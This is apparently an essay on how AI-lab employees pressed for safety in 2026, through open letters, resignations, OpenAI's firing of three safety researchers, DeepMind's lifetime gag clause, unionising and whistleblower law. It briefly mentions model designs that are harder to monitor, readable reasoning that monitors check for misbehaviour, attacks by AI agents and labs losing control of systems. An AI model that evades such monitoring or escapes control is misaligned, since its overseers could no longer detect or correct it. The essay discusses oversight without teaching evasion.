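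On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It had 1,171 signatories a day later and more than 1,300 by 9 September, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that agreement among so many staff from different companies was striking.

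Signing was probably safe for most employees, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. The letter also asked little of the employers, as it did not call on any company to pause, run longer tests or keep a particular promise. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that nobody was willing to stop alone. Companies have used the same reasoning to weaken their pause pledges.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Davis's convention among engineers requires this kind of common knowledge. A researcher who had worried privately could now look up which colleagues and competitors shared the worry. But someone who wants the government to prepare for a slowdown might still sign a rushed test report.

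Researchers have probably had more success changing their companies' politics. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that employees believed they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

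Curi attributed this influence to the scarcity of such researchers, since the most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI said it based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives also had political reasons to change course, because regulation had begun to look inevitable and they wanted to help shape it. Researchers may therefore have sped up a change that was already under way.

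### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all written publicly about the dangers of AI. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

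The researchers had also been raising a technical concern inside the company about designs OpenAI was exploring, which could be more capable but harder to monitor. Current reasoning models write out much of their working in text, which people and monitoring software can check for signs of misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that the security team, suspecting a leak about such designs to an outside safety researcher, asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

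Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) collects posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

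In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three fired researchers asked the company to keep its models open to monitoring and honour its promise to let outside assessors work inside it. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, promised to embed outside assessors and agreed that models should remain possible to monitor.

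OpenAI has published no evidence of the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks an unreleased design, even to a safety researcher. But the firings, whatever the reason, could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators. If employees do not know which messages led to the dismissals, their safest course is to say as little as possible.

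The researchers' fear that OpenAI would cut off METR has not come true so far. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Resignations over the race to build AI

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation in February 2026 in a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Sharma had not mentioned that decision or any other breach, so his letter gave colleagues and regulators nothing specific to investigate.

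Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising would tempt the company to exploit this information. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first version to honour the promise but worried that later ones would not. OpenAI continued with the advertisements. Although she objected to a commercial decision, critics of safety policies commonly raise a similar concern that a company may abandon a rule when following it becomes expensive.

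In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Some staff who stayed agreed with him publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were racing because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

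Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Two serving employees had now confirmed some of Coxon's claims, which made the claims harder to dismiss as those of a disgruntled former employee.

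Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that the listing made many employees millionaires. Coxon may therefore have given up a lot of money, although employees who leave usually keep shares they have already earned.

Later that month, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Altman supported the plan. Anthropic then agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, except to model designs and some other information. Coxon's resignation, the July letter and the recent attacks by AI agents may each have contributed.

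Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was joining METR because an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hoped to show that independent checks were possible. This kind of exit is less of a loss than Hirschman feared, because METR can use what Benton learned at Anthropic to examine several companies. But he can no longer object when an Anthropic team plans a test, and METR needs the companies' permission for internal access.

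David Robinson made a more practical argument when he left OpenAI's safety team. In an essay for The Atlantic in October, he wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which was becoming too dangerous as models grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he said the work required "something much closer to perfection the first time".

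Robinson described his former colleagues as intelligent and well-meaning, so he did not think better people would solve the problem. An ordinary engineer can run a reactor safely if the procedures allow for mistakes. The comparison with AI has limits, because a nuclear operator runs a design that engineers have studied for decades, while AI researchers train new models partly to find out what the models can do. But this difference may be a reason to proceed more slowly, as Robinson wanted.

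OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving the monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson resigned days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so he thought the company's standard of care was too low even when it was willing to cancel a release.

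### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

The best-known departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 were over military work. Sofia Liguori was a research engineer who used machine learning to make electricity grids more efficient. In February she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office, and in April she used sick leave and holiday to stop work after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon. She resigned in October, having concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

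Liguori distinguished her reasons from fears of uncontrollable AI. She thought that attention to rogue models let managers avoid responsibility for choices they were making now. Google told the BBC that it reviewed its public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policies. It rejects the suggestion that its technology is harming civilians.

Her departure drew attention to a clause in British employees' contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, published the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had raised the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, but nothing had changed. After he and Liguori went public, dozens of current employees discussed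 the clause on an internal messaging platform.

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google then said it had removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts, but existing contracts stayed the same. By 1 December it was considering amending those too, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. So within about six weeks, publicity had achieved more than Kirsch's internal complaint. The military contracts that led both researchers to resign remained in place.

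A clause can frighten employees even if a court would not enforce it. An employee considering an interview would have to find a lawyer and risk a dispute with one of the world's richest companies. One DeepMind employee therefore suspected that the clause existed to intimidate staff. Even a researcher who only wants to describe how a safety policy works in practice might reasonably stay silent.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

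In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship (Bengio, 2026). If he is right, a careful tester may help a company release a dangerous model by making the release look responsible.

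Bengio also wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Researchers who stay at a company to influence it may similarly come to accept decisions that once alarmed them. Hirschman described a related problem among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could listen politely without changing the policy.

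There are good reasons to stay, and Bengio acknowledged that employees have much more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in the outcome, though this does not make his argument wrong. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI designed to be safe and wants to hire researchers. It gives people who leave somewhere to go, especially since Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

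The podcast host Rob Wiblin wants some staff to resign publicly and others to object loudly from inside. He argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that employees will see them as "the bad guys" and that recruiting will become harder. In one of his examples, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. After strong public criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin thought the promised changes still left states unable to halt a dangerous model, and urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure.

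When staff resign, the effect on peer norms depends on who replaces them. Hanna, the invented researcher, has four days for a three-week test. Suppose that six of the ten testers on her team would insist on reporting the missing days. Three of the six resign, and the company hires three replacements who each have a 20 percent chance of insisting. The expected number who would insist falls from 6 to 3.6, from a majority of the team to a minority. Newcomers who learn what is normal from their colleagues will learn a lower standard.

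That loss could be worthwhile if the three achieve more outside, for example by advising a regulator. It would matter less if managers had been ignoring all six. Researchers therefore need to ask what their objections have changed, not just whether they feel free to object. A tester whose objections have led to longer tests has a stronger case for staying than one whose manager listens sympathetically and then keeps the launch date.

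Hirschman's theory also suggests deciding in advance what would make staying pointless. Employees can threaten to resign only before they leave, and they have little to bargain with if they never would. Hanna could tell her manager privately that she will resign if the company publishes a misleading report, but the manager may not believe her if she has no savings or needs her job to keep a visa.

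### The case for organising

In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that employees who stay should organise. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, was already supporting interested employees and looking for ways to do more. Alexander did not think employees needed an officially recognised union. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over working conditions. A company may not fire them for belonging to such a group or planning demands together.

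Many safety demands also concern working conditions, such as the staffing of a safety team, protection for whistleblowers and fair procedures before a dismissal. Employees could ask the company to hire outside evaluators by a fixed date, or to publish how much computing power the safety teams receive. OpenAI's Superalignment team might have benefited from an organised workforce that could ask the company every quarter for the computing power it had promised the team.

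Alexander relies on bargaining power for demands unrelated to working conditions. Employees can strike over these demands, but the company can then legally fire them. He thinks it would hesitate because top researchers are so hard to replace. He expects this leverage to shrink as AI automates their work, perhaps from 2027, so he wants them to organise soon. The earlier calculation about refusals supports his reasoning, since a strike can stop work that needs most of the staff but not a task that one willing person can do.

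Alexander also imagines employees of two companies agreeing to refuse to build a model design that would be hard to monitor. Each company could then forgo the design without losing ground to the other, and he argues that workers' agreements attract less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies. But he admits this example may be borderline legal. It would look especially suspicious if executives had arranged it through their staff.

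American labour law also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct other employees. Some senior researchers who lead teams may therefore have no protection, although managers give them the most attention. A dismissed employee may also have to argue for years about whether the company punished them for organising or, as OpenAI said of its three researchers, for their handling of confidential information.

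An organised workforce would not necessarily put safety first. In 2023 OpenAI's staff acted together to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed, and many employees now own valuable shares. A staff group might campaign for higher pay or against military contracts and take no position on how long to test a model.

### The union vote at DeepMind's London office

Staff at DeepMind in London have gone furthest towards a formal union. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there supported asking Google to recognise that union and another, Unite. The figure covers only union members, so it does not show what the whole office thought. The campaigners wanted Google to end Israeli and American military use of its AI, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

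As of 1 December, the office's 1,200 employees had not yet voted. Steinhorn reported that the union would win the right to negotiate for all of them if more people voted for it than against. Organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part. They also thought Google feared losing its researchers, who would be hard to replace.

Even a victory might not give staff a say over which projects they work on. Management argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. Google could agree to discuss more, but the law would not require it to accept a right to refuse projects. Employees have talked about a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

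Such a right would be more useful to Hanna than a ban on military contracts, if it covered unsafe tests as well as weapons. Her manager could still ask a colleague to sign the report, so the union would also need a rule that the colleague must be told why Hanna refused.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who report a danger, but the rules vary:

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
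|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | The employer or a public authority, and in limited cases the public |
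| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill before the US Congress) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, serious security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |

SB 53 bars frontier AI companies from using contracts to prevent protected reports and from punishing the people who make them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform their directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

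Hanna tests models for dangerous abilities, so she would almost certainly qualify. If her company's published framework required three weeks of testing and her manager allowed four days, she could report the breach to the attorney general. But if the framework let managers decide how long to test, she would need reasonable cause to believe that there was a specific and substantial danger. A clean result from a weak test may not give her reasonable cause, because it leaves her unsure whether the danger exists.

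That part of SB 53 does not cover engineers who notice a problem but are not responsible for managing these risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Neither law gives general protection to someone who talks to a journalist. SB 53 also does not list independent evaluators such as METR among those staff can report to, although such evaluators may be better able than a state lawyer to judge whether a test was adequate. An employee in Korbak's position would therefore depend on the company's own rules about what to share.

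The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Staff can report directly to a public authority without first telling their employer. They can go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Contracts cannot remove these rights. But the directive protects reports of illegal conduct, so it would not cover a researcher who reports that a company has lawfully weakened a voluntary promise.

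British whistleblowing law, which applies to DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who disclose dangers to health and safety as well as legal breaches, provided they reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A lifetime ban on criticism can still restrict opinions that do not qualify for protection, such as the view that a company's safety culture is poor.

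Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill would fill an important gap by protecting people who report substantial dangers, including those that no law forbids. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

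Anthropic's stock market listing gives its employees another form of protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed American companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager or a federal agency. If Anthropic misled investors about a safety test, the Act would protect a tester who reported it, even if the tester was mainly worried about the public rather than investors.

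Legal protection does not keep a whistleblower anonymous. Alexander warns that companies may check who repeatedly opened a document before it leaked, and that someone who first complained internally becomes an obvious suspect when the information later gets out. The ACM code encourages members to consider internal channels before breaking a rule, so members who follow it and later become whistleblowers could be easier to identify. Psst, a nonprofit that advises technology workers, can help staff think about this risk before they complain to anyone.

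### Whether protest makes companies follow their policies

A protest enforces a safety policy if it leads the company to run a test, keep a limit or delay a release when the company would otherwise have broken the policy. None of the public protests of 2026 clearly did this. Coxon objected to the race as a whole, Robinson to the general level of care, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* to the lack of tools for a joint slowdown. Hitzig and the DeepMind researchers were not mainly concerned with frontier safety policies.

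Staff who know about a particular breach often cannot describe it without revealing confidential information. They can complain internally, where outsiders will not see the result, or criticise the company in general terms. A reader who relies on public resignations will therefore probably overestimate how often researchers object to the whole enterprise and underestimate how often they object to a specific test.

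General criticism can still make later breaches easier to detect. If the pressure on Anthropic helped METR gain access to the company, METR may notice a shortened test that employees would have been afraid to report. Google's changes to its contracts may also allow a former tester to speak about a future breach. These gains depend on companies continuing to allow access and criticism, unless the law requires them to.

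If Hanna resigned and wrote only that her company was moving too fast, journalists might report it, but nobody could use the letter to stop the launch. A regulator would know exactly which records to ask for if she wrote instead that the company had tested a named model for four days rather than the fifteen its framework required. The company might sue her for publishing that sentence, but SB 53 would protect her if she sent it to the attorney general while she still had the job.
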